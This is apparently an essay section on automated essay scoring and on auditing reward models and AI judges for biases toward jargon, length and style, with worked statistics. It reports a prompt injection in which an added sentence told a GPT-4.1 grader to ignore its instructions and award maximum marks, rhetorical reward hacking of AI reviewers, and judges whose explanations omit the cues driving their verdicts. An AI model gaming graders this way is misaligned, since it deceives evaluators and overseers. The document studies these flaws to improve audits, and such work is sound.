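For the GRE, the test makers always had a trained person score each essay first. If e-rater's score was close to the human one, they averaged the two. If not, they dropped e-rater's score and had a second person score the essay. This comparison would have caught a BABEL essay, because no trained rater would give it a 5.

The procedure is less effective against small errors. If a person gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 4.5 because of its vocabulary, the two scores are probably close enough to be averaged, and the student gains a quarter of a point. Perelman argues that coaching schools teach students to collect such gains. He cites a study by ETS researchers in which e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The researchers suggested memorised passages as one possible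 reason, since a person might notice that they were slightly off topic while the software would detect only good grammar and structure.

Cahill and colleagues built a detector for the nonsense essays by training a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on BABEL essays and on real essays that e-rater had scored about as highly. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays held back for testing. They then ran it on 434,656 real exam essays to see how many it would wrongly flag. It flagged 90, according to their results table (the abstract gives 76, which is the number for one of the five tasks). Human raters had given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or marked them as impossible to score.

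The detector used the same features as e-rater. For one of them, word rarity, the BABEL essays and the real ones did not overlap at all, so the numbers e-rater had already calculated were enough to identify the nonsense perfectly. But its weighted average kept raising the score as words got rarer, even at the extreme. A grader can have all the information it needs and still fail because of how it turns that information into a score.

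Perelman argues that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he expects the detector to miss such essays. Cahill and colleagues concede that BABEL is an extreme case and that text with "only some nonsense" would be harder to identify, though they doubt that it would fool e-rater as well as BABEL essays do. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from real ones fairly well on four tasks, but the two overlapped considerably on the fifth.

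### Fluent essays with little to say

Essays written by language models have since shown the problem in a more realistic form. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models write 2,000 GRE essays, which e-rater and experienced human raters then scored. The human raters did not know that machines had written any of the essays. GPT-4o's essays averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from the human raters, while those by an early Llama model averaged 4.04 from e-rater and 1.82 from the human raters.

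Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to nearly faultless language with shallow content. They did not vary the wording, so their results don't show whether vocabulary in particular caused it. They do show how a proxy for quality can fail when applied to a new kind of writer. Among students, correct and varied language was a fair sign of a well-developed argument, but the early Llama model could produce such language without the argument.

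*AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) is a research director's account of ETS's current position. Hao accepts that language features are often only indirect indicators of reasoning, but denies that the inflated scores reveal a flaw in e-rater, arguing that AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That is a fair defence of the original design for supervised exams. It is a less convincing answer to the earlier criticism, because BABEL had broken the same assumption in 2014 with random words and a set of sentence patterns.

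### From hand-made features to language models

Like e-rater, reward models can learn shortcuts from human judgments. E-rater's preference for rare words does not carry over, because ETS's designers chose word rarity as a feature and a language model has no such built-in feature. Even among older neural graders, rare words could lower the score. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) tested two of these graders on 15 BABEL essays and estimated how much each word contributed to the score. In one grader, a memory network, "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the score, while common words such as "celebration" raised it. It still gave one of the nonsense essays 18 points out of 30, and the other grader gave the same essay 22.

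Language models can also use the meaning of a text, which e-rater could not. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tests a system that scores students' short answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5-series models look for particular behaviours in each answer, such as suggesting a way to settle a conflict, and a regression turns these findings into a score. Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the test. The system is meant to ignore writing quality, and it largely did.

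Another model rewrote 545 answers in simpler or more difficult language. The originals scored 3.11 on average, the simplest versions 2.89 and the most difficult 3.22. The simplest versions were also about a fifth shorter, so lost content may explain some of the drop. The most difficult versions were also shorter than the originals but scored slightly higher, which suggests that style has a small effect. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score by 0.29 points. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, the same trick raised the scores given by an older neural grader by 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

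Walsh and Ivan added the same sentence to every answer, promising to act in a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental way, and the average score rose slightly, by 0.17 points. The promise is relevant to conduct, so the gain isn't purely a reward for wording, but a student could memorise the sentence and use it for any question.

A grader that reads for meaning may also obey instructions written in the essay, a weakness that e-rater did not have. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers took 100 ninth-grade essays and added a sentence to each, telling the grader, GPT-4.1, to ignore its instructions and award the maximum score. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2.

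There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which a prompted language model grades BABEL essays. A current model would probably identify them as nonsense, but that is easier than finding the flaw in the release argument from the first section. That argument uses technical terms correctly and every sentence makes sense, but one conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. A grader could reject every BABEL essay and still miss that kind of flaw.

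## Testing a grader by rewording

To test whether technical terms help a flawed argument get past a grader, a researcher can rewrite the argument in plain words and compare the two scores. This method, called *counterfactual rewording*, changes one feature of the text and keeps the substance the same. Language models can rewrite a whole passage fluently, which avoids the misused synonyms of the ETS experiment, but they also make changes they weren't asked to make.

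### Why one rewrite misleads

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and left the others clean. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch its opening letter from a vowel to a consonant, or the reverse, and scored everything with a reward model. One review with typos scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, as it nearly always did whatever the instruction was, so comparing only these two scores would wrongly suggest that the reward model takes off two points for an opening vowel.

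*VoirDire* (2026) reuses GPT-4 rewrites that were supposed to add only formatting or references, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the original answer. A rewrite that removes jargon could mislead in the same way, since the rewriter might also shorten the text, smooth its sentences or add an explanation.

Some of the score change may come from the mere fact that a language model rewrote the text. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), five AI reviewers scored research papers before and after rewrites in two opposite directions on a dimension labelled "technical". Among papers with low original ratings, the average soundness score rose by 0.175 after rewrites in one direction and by 0.096 after rewrites in the other. A researcher who had tested only one direction would have attributed the whole rise to it. The difference between the two rises, about 0.08, is a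 better estimate of the direction's effect.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, builds on this idea by never comparing a rewrite with an original. It compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Let R(y) be the grader's score for a text y, and let Re(y, plain) and Re(y, jargon) be a model's rewrites of y in each kind of wording. The effect of jargon on one text is then:

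δ = R(Re(Re(y, plain), jargon)) − R(Re(y, plain)), if y starts out in jargon

δ = R(Re(y, jargon)) − R(Re(Re(y, jargon), plain)), if y starts out plain

The estimate is the average of δ over all texts. In the film example, the second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite. The estimated effect of the vowel for that review is therefore zero, as it should be.

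To see why this works, suppose that a score is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the wording and the substance. The other, b, depends on side features that the rewriter may alter, such as typos and fluency. For a text that starts out in jargon, the two comparisons give:

original − rewrite = effect of jargon + b(original) − b(rewrite)

second rewrite − first rewrite = effect of jargon + b(second rewrite) − b(first rewrite)

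In the first line, the b terms usually differ because the rewriter has tidied only one of the texts. In the second line, they cancel on average if the rewriter leaves the same mix of side features whichever direction it rewrites in. RATE relies on that condition and on the two parts of the score adding together.

As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the vowel reviews, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores both drifted further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. On several leading reward models, where the true effects are unknown, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison did. Some reported "length bias" may therefore come from the data used to measure it. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the method to measure the effect of jargon on reward models.

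The assumption about side features is less safe for jargon than for opening vowels. Explaining "corrigible" in everyday words takes a whole phrase, so plain rewrites tend to be longer. If a grader adds 0.3 points for the extra length and 0.5 points for jargon, RATE would report a jargon effect of only 0.2. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the two sets of rewrites on length and other measurable features before trusting the estimate.

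Adding jargon to plain texts can also change scores by a different amount than removing it from technical ones. Reber and colleagues define a separate average effect for each, and an audit of safety arguments should report both, since the plain texts may come mostly from novices and the technical ones from specialists. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

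### Other ways to keep the argument fixed

A researcher who doesn't trust a model to reword a text can leave the text unchanged and add a fixed sentence before or after it. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, did this with 600 chatbot replies to harmful requests and used a program to check that all 2,700 altered versions contained the original reply verbatim. Some safety judges changed many of their verdicts, while others changed almost none. No content was lost, but the added content may sometimes have caused the changes, so Zhou and colleagues separate sentences that add only a tone, such as a disclaimer, from those that add a claim, such as that the reply is for a university course. Because this method only adds text, it can't show what happens when a technical term replaces an everyday one.

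Deleting text by rule is almost as strict. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) removes one habit at a time, such as a closing summary or a stock phrase, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Its checks found that none of the 10,907 summary deletions also removed an answer line. The rule for disclaimers was less reliable, as only 87% of the sentences it deleted were disclaimers.

Paraphrase tests change much more of the text. For *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues had a Llama model paraphrase the prompt and both responses in pairs from RewardBench. The better response should still be better after paraphrasing, but the accuracy of one leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 91% to 75%, and that of another, internlm2-20b-reward, fell from 88% to 80%. Some of this drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since Wu and colleagues could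 check only a small sample by hand.

They also trained a reward model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. On the safety pairs, paraphrasing lowered a normally trained model's accuracy by 11.8 points and the new model's by 3.9. But the new model was less accurate on the original safety pairs, at 78.9% compared with 84.6%.

These tests reword both responses. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) does the same, using GPT-4o to polish the word choice, formality and flow of both answers without changing their claims. This design is right for testing whether a ranking depends on wording, but it cannot show whether a grader prefers polished text, because both answers have been polished. To measure a preference for jargon, researchers have to add jargon to only one of the two versions.

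### An audit of 26 reward models

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for effects too small to reverse a ranking. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn each pair of scores into a confidence, the probability that the better response is preferred, and measured how far it fell after each of ten kinds of change. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. For example, an average fall of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an effect size of 0.3.

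A sign-flip test checked whether a fall in score could be due to chance. It randomly flipped the signs of the individual score differences many times and counted how often the result was at least as large as the real one. If the change in wording had no systematic effect, falls and rises would be equally likely, so random flips should often produce a result as large as the real one.

On general chat questions, replacing key words in the responses with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 reward models. The significant effect sizes ranged from about 0.11 to 0.45. Across the ten kinds of change, the models were steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. This is a bad sign for grading alignment reasoning, which seldom has a final answer to check.

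Zang and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on matching words more than on understanding them. But they also describe synonym replacement as altering the "semantic core" of a response. If it does, a change in confidence may be justified. The result shows that many reward models are sensitive to word choice, but not how much of that sensitivity is a mistake.

They also tested whether the audit predicts training results. They picked five reward models with low sensitivity on the chat questions and five with high, and trained two language models with each, one on clean data and one on data with the same kinds of change. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the language model trained on changed data did against the one trained on clean data (rank correlation −0.88). Picking reward models from the two extremes probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

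### Changing the argument but not the words

A grader that gave every text a 7 would pass every paraphrase test. An audit therefore also needs a *contrast set*, a group of cases in which a small change in wording changes the correct grade. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes how experts build one by making small edits that change the correct label of test examples. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premise for the girl and her ox was an edit of this kind.

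*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two responses that differ only in one technical term. The correct response explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. A reward model scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer response with the same mistake.

Their benchmark varies both correctness and style. Each correct and each incorrect response comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. "Hard accuracy" covers the comparisons in which the correct response has the plainer style. One leading reward model of 2024 got 46.6% of these right, slightly worse than chance. *BiasReducer* (2026) still evaluates reward models on these hard comparisons. The benchmark doesn't completely isolate style, though, because the concise versions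 are summaries. In the safety section they average fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), while the formatted versions have around 400, so a preference for the longer response could partly be a preference for more information.

Contrast tests can also show that a judge hardly responds to substance. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a model write two answers to the same medical conversation, one meeting a rubric criterion and one violating it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the judge reversed its verdict even less often, in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of these failures may be due to mistakes by the small model that wrote the test material. Still, a low flip rate under rewording is not enough to recommend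 a judge, because a judge like this one might keep its verdict only because it hardly responds to substance.

### Repeat scoring and paired verdicts

AI judges usually generate their verdicts with some randomness, so a verdict can change even when the text doesn't. Researchers measure this *noise floor* by showing a judge the same input several times and counting how often its verdict changes. Zhou and colleagues scored each original reply three times and counted the replies whose verdicts differed. For most judges, 1.5% or less of the replies did, but for one it was 4.8%, higher than any change the added sentences produced in that judge's verdicts. Without the repeats, researchers could have mistaken its random changes for an effect of tone.

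The reworded texts need repeated scoring too, because new wording can make a judge less consistent as well as more lenient. Zhou and colleagues scored some of the altered replies three times and took the majority verdict. Close comparisons may need more repeats. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials.

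Scoring a text repeatedly averages out noise but not bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges scoring essays were consistently wrong, each in its own direction. It also found that between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats came from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The noise floor therefore applies only to a particular judge at particular settings. An ordinary reward model has almost no noise of this kind because it calculates its score directly, but the rewrites still vary, so making several of each text is useful.

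An unchanged copy is also a useful control for more complicated questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined why two versions of a Gemma judge disagreed about certain texts. Both versions rescored 24 texts in three forms: unchanged, compressed, and rewritten at the same length without hedging or emphasis. The unchanged texts closely reproduced the earlier disagreement, so it was not noise. Neither edit measurably changed the disagreement, so length and tone were probably not the cause.

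Once the noise floor is known, the remaining question is whether changes go mainly in one direction. Consider an invented judge that passes any argument it scores 7 or more out of 10. It reads 40 flawed arguments, first in plain words and then in jargon:

| Invented verdicts on 40 flawed arguments | Jargon: pass | Jargon: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: pass | 1 | 2 |
| Plain: fail | 14 | 23 |

The judge correctly failed 37 of the plain versions, and 14 of those verdicts changed, a flip rate of 38%. If 5% of verdicts changed when the judge reread identical text, that flip rate would be far above the noise floor.

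The *McNemar test* uses only the 16 arguments whose verdict changed. If jargon had no tendency to help or hurt, each change would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go from fail to pass or from pass to fail. The exact test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2:

p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2)] / 2^16 = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536 ≈ 0.004

Here C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 16. A split this uneven would happen by chance about four times in a thousand. An 8 to 8 split would show that the judge is unstable, but would give no evidence that it favours jargon. The test is more sensitive than a comparison of two separate groups of arguments, because each argument serves as its own control. A researcher who tries many kinds of wording has to correct for the number of tests, or some will look significant by luck.

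### A worked audit

The invented audit so far includes only flawed arguments, so it can't show whether jargon helps them more than it helps sound ones. For that, each of the 40 topics needs four texts, like the four versions of the release argument in which a model passes a test it was trained on. An expert writes a sound and a flawed argument that differ in one inference, and puts each into plain words and into jargon. The judge scores all 160 texts separately, in random order and several times each. Suppose that the mean scores, again invented, are these:

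| | Plain | Jargon | Gain from jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Flawed argument | 4.9 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Gain from soundness | 1.9 | 0.9 | |

The average effect of vocabulary is the mean of the two gains from jargon:

(0.6 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.1

The average effect of substance is the mean of the two gains from soundness:

(1.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.4

This judge responds to both. But the averages hide how they combine, which is what the *interaction* measures:

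1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0

Jargon adds a full point more to a flawed argument than to a sound one. This makes the judge less able to tell them apart, since the gap between their scores shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.9. If a judge added 1.1 points for jargon to every argument, the interaction would be zero and the gap would be the same with or without jargon.

An interaction can also come from the limits of the scale. Sound arguments start higher and have less room to rise, so the researcher should check whether many of them were already close to 10. The figures of 1.4 and 1.1 describe the judge's scores on these 160 texts, and they don't show that substance generally affects this judge's scores more than vocabulary does. Subtler flaws would lower the 1.4, and heavier jargon might raise the 1.1.

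The most worrying comparison is between the flawed argument in jargon (6.5) and the sound one in plain words (6.8). The sound argument scores only 0.3 points higher on average, and the averages don't show how often it scores higher. Suppose the difference follows a bell curve across topics, with a mean of 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the flawed argument would score higher on about 16% of topics, or 6 of the 40. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it would score higher on about 42%, or 17 of the 40.

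The audit should also count how often a flawed answer wins. When a developer uses a grader to pick the best of several answers, only the order of the scores matters, and a flawed answer that wins by a tenth of a point still gets picked. Hard accuracy in *RM-Bench* is a similar measure, the share of comparisons in which a correct but plainer response wins.

### Does the judge's explanation name the cue?

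Two studies suggest that reading an AI judge's explanations of its verdicts is no substitute for running an audit. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a made-up label to each text stating who had written it or when, but left the text unchanged. They then asked the judge to choose between the two texts and give a short reason.

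When the first answer in each pair was labeled "2025" and the second "1950", GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. The same swap shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points. No explanation from either judge mentioned a label, for any of the labels or on either dataset. The judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

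*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with six judges, found more varied results. Date labels moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned them. But on the question pairs, where date labels moved Gemma 3 27B's choices by 37 points and Qwen3 235B's by 32, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%. Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated moved Qwen3's choices between stories by 74 points, and it mentioned them in 13% of cases.

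Explanations could also mention a cue that had little effect on the choices. On the question pairs, Qwen3 mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have missed most of the date effects and suspected an ethnicity effect despite little evidence of one in the choices.

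The reported shifts are net figures, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, and some judges may have changed more verdicts than the figures show. The judges are also well behind current models. More importantly, labels about authors and dates are not vocabulary. A label is a separate sentence that clearly should not count and would be easy to mention in an explanation. Terminology is part of the text being judged, so an explanation that cites "precise terminology" might reflect a real merit, a bias or both. Explanations are therefore likely to be even harder to interpret for jargon than for labels, and an auditor would still have to change the words and compare the scores.

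### When the plain version loses content

The main objection to these tests is that replacing a technical term may lose some of its meaning, as when "obedient" replaces "corrigible". If the plain version of an argument is vaguer, a grader should score it lower.

The best way to preserve meaning when rewording is to spell a term out instead of looking for a synonym. For example, "corrigible" can become "does not resist being corrected or shut down". This makes the text longer, so the audit also needs a jargon version of about the same length, padded with material that adds no claims.

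Someone who has not seen the originals should then list the claims and inferences in each version, and the researcher should repair or drop any pair whose lists differ. Automatic checks help with features a computer can recognise, such as numbers and length. The edits in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* typically preserved every number, and the rewrites without hedging kept 98% of the original length. But a rewrite can keep every number and still lose the word "unless", so these checks can't replace a reader.

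Experts can also score both versions without knowing which is which. If they gave the jargon versions 0.4 points more on average, the invented judge's 1.1-point effect would be 0.7 points larger than theirs. This comparison is only a guide, because experts may also favour their field's vocabulary. Asking them whether two versions make the same claims is safer than asking which is better.

Another control is to delete a claim but keep the jargon. If deleting a supporting claim from the flawed arguments lowered their scores by 0.2 points, a small accidental loss of content would be a poor explanation for a 1.6-point gap between their jargon and plain versions.

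In the invented audit, plain wording lowered the scores of sound arguments by 0.6 points and those of flawed arguments by 1.6, which is further evidence that the grader rewards vocabulary. If scores fell only because plain wording is less precise, the sound arguments should have lost at least as much as the flawed ones, since a precise term helps most where the reasoning supports it. Lost precision is a poor explanation for the flawed arguments' larger drop, because their conclusions don't follow in either version.

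Some terms will fail these checks because no plain phrase of reasonable length has the same meaning. The researcher should leave them out of the comparison and report how many there were, since a grader may respond differently to them than to terms that were easy to replace.

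## Jargon and reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to test whether four reward models and three AI judges favour jargon. They also tested these graders on four other features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Their experiments are the most direct evidence so far on technical vocabulary, but the questions came mostly from ordinary chatbot use and did not call for alignment reasoning.

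### The test and its two measures

The researchers tested jargon, length and structure with 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For jargon, GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer with "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon", and then rewrote the result in simple language for non-experts. The graders compared the two rewrites. For sycophancy, the researchers used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research, where a good answer has to be specific.

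One of their examples shows how hard it is to add jargon without adding information. In the plain version, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". In the jargon version, physical activity "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization", which adds a mechanism, the breakdown of fat. Some of the pairs may therefore test extra detail as well as vocabulary.

The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a dataset of roughly 80,000 preference pairs. The AI judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote became the human label. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, and crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for the other features.

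For pair i, let d_i be the grader's score for the version with more jargon minus its score for the plain version. Let h_i be 1 if most of the people preferred the jargon version and 0 otherwise. The expression 1[d_i > 0] equals 1 when the grader prefers the jargon version and 0 when it does not. Over N pairs, the two measures are:

skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[d_i > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |1[d_i > 0] − h_i|

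*Skew* is how often the grader prefers the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is how often the grader disagrees with the human majority. For example, if a grader prefers the jargon version only in the first two of ten pairs, and the human majority prefers it only in the last two, the grader's skew is 20%, the same as the majority's. But they disagree on four pairs, so the grader's miscalibration is 40%.

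### People disliked jargon more than the reward models did

On average, the reward models chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, while the human majority chose it 20.9% of the time. Miscalibration was above 50%. The reward models had no overall preference for jargon, but unlike the people, they didn't mark it down. An average near 50% could also come from one reward model that usually chooses jargon and another that usually rejects it.

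A miscalibration above 50% sounds worse than a coin toss, but it is close to what these skews would produce if the reward models' choices had nothing to do with people's. With a grader's skew of s and a human skew of h, the expected disagreement would be:

s × (1 − h) + (1 − s) × h = 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 0.49

So the reward models' choices barely predicted which jargon versions people would like. Inconsistency in the human votes may be partly responsible. After Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and split votes, 91 jargon pairs remained, with an agreement rate of 77.3%. That rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people voting by coin toss would average 75%. The raters clearly preferred plain wording overall, but they agreed little about which pairs were exceptions. The gap in skew is therefore firmer evidence than the miscalibration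 figure.

The crowd workers were general readers, but GPT-4o was told to write the jargon for "a technically proficient audience". Specialists might have chosen the jargon version more often. The 20.9% is a reasonable target for a chatbot that serves the public, but not necessarily for a judge of safety research, whose readers know the terms.

The results for structure show why the human comparison is needed. The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. They chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs.

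The AI judges had different weaknesses from the reward models. They disagreed with people most about length and vagueness, not jargon. They chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A result about jargon in reward models is therefore weak evidence about AI judges.

### How much the training data explains

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose that the reward models learned these biases from imbalances in their training data. In Skywork pairs where only one response was structured, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Structure had both the larger imbalance in the training data and the larger skew in the reward models, which fits the explanation.

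Amplification explains the jargon results less well, because reward models that had simply amplified the tilt would have chosen the jargon version more than half of the time, and these did not. The jargon versions may also have been less clear, which lowered their scores. Or jargon may have tended to occur in better responses in the training data, and the reward models learned to recognise what made those responses better.

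The researchers also measured how well each feature predicted choices between the rewritten versions. Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. They conclude that reward models rely too much on such features. But these averages say little about jargon. For a yes-or-no feature, with the two versions in random order, the correlation is:

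r = 2 × skew − 1

The reward models' average skew for jargon would give a correlation of about −0.05, compared with +0.79 for structure. People's skew for jargon would give −0.58. The average of +0.36 is probably due much more to features such as structure than to jargon.

In the training data, jargon had a small positive correlation with human choices, but people tended to reject it in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon was easier to notice once they had isolated it. Training several reward models on data with different amounts of jargon in the chosen responses would test their explanation better, but they did not do this. How a reward model scores jargon could also depend on the language model it was trained from, which had already learned a great deal about words.

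### Scoring one word at a time

Another way to look for favoured words is to score each one alone. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten reward models, including all four from the jargon study. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

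Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, the opposite of how e-rater scores them. The relationship was significant in eight of the ten models for this question, and in all ten when the question asked for the "best" thing. This is partly because positive words are common in English. After the researchers adjusted for that, the relationship remained significant in five models for "greatest" and only two for "best", but in eight for "worst". Some rare words were exceptions, such as "sonder", which one model scored near the top. The results give no sign of a general bonus for rare or learned words, but they can't show how a reward model treats "corrigible" when the word serves a purpose in an argument.

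One reward model gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores, alongside fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues also compared reward models' rankings with those from a website where people rank thousands of concepts. People ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that terms for minority groups appear mostly in the rejected responses of safety data. If these low scores carry over to longer texts, an argument about discrimination could lose points for naming the people it concerns.

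A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), found that some word preferences exist before preference training. The study used 54 versions of the question and word lists that psychologists had compiled. When the question was about something good, Llama-based reward models ranked words for personal achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

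The researchers then trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on identical data. With the Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In other runs, reducing it substantially seemed to require about 100,000 pairs or more. Two reward models can therefore learn from the same preferences and still favour different words, and counting the jargon in the preference data would not reveal this difference. The word lists covered values, not technical terms, so it is unclear whether jargon works the same way.

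A reward model can also learn a strong preference for one keyword. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compared two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, similar in content, only one of which contained the term "AI". The paper's base reward model preferred the response with "AI" in 76.9% of pairs, and average scores were 5.84 with the term and 5.23 without it. Four outside reward models more often preferred the response without it. Such a preference seems to depend on a model's training, so an audit of one reward model can't show that another is free of it.

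### Training against jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds rewritten examples to the training data. For jargon, they had GPT-4o label which responses in the Skywork pairs contained it, then selected pairs in which neither did. GPT-4o added jargon to only the rejected response in each pair, producing 750 new pairs in which the plain response was the right choice. The researchers added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena, with jargon about as frequent as in the original data, and trained the existing reward models further on the mixture.

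The Bradley–Terry formula shows why this works. Suppose a reward model's score is the quality of the response plus a bonus b if it contains jargon. In an invented example, the chosen response has quality 1.0 and no jargon, and the rejected one has quality 0.6 and contains jargon. If b is 0.2, the chosen response leads by 0.2 points and has a 0.55 probability of being preferred. If b is −0.5, it leads by 0.9 points and the probability is 0.71. Training therefore lowers b, and nothing in the new pairs keeps b from going below zero.

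The method's main danger is that it could teach a reward model to reject jargon instead of favoring it. The response with jargon is the wrong one in all 750 new pairs, so a model could get every pair right by using that shortcut alone. Only the Chatbot Arena examples, some of which may have jargon in the better response, work against that shortcut.

The researchers ran the same procedure for each of the other features. These were the changes in percentage points, rounded:

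| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −30 | −23 (−36 to −9) |
| Jargon | −26 | −17 (−31 to −3) |
| Length | −15 | −3 (−18 to 11) |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +4 (−11 to 19) |
| Structure | −10 | +5 (−5 to 15) |

After retraining, the reward models' miscalibration on jargon fell by 17.1 points, and their skew ended up close to people's 20.9%. Most of that fall could have come from choosing plain versions more often, without the models getting any better at identifying when jargon helps. If their choices were still unrelated to people's, the earlier formula would predict a fall of 15 points, from 49% to about 34%. The retrained models did worse than a rule of always choosing the plain version, which would have disagreed with people on only 20.9% of pairs.

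Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. The intervals include zero, so these rises may be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and training against lists moved them away from the human preference. A developer would need to know how much jargon competent readers want in safety arguments before training a judge to favor it less.

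Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. When the researchers trained against jargon, length and vagueness together, the average score fell by about 0.9%, and the jargon skew fell to just over 23%. They acknowledge that RewardBench is a coarse check. It might not reveal that a reward model had started to penalize precise terms. Pairs like the "superposition" and "entanglement" answers in RM-Bench would be better at detecting this.

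*BiasReducer* offers a comparison with a similar kind of training. Its researchers fine-tuned five reward models on pairs rewritten to change features such as length and confidence. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose by only 2.0 points on average, and one model got slightly worse. Their own method, which raised accuracy by 8.3 points, edits only w, the list of weights in the final layer that produces the score. BiasReducer finds the direction c in which the internal state shifts as a feature gets stronger, and reduces the weights along it:

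w_new = w − λ × (w·c / c·c) × c

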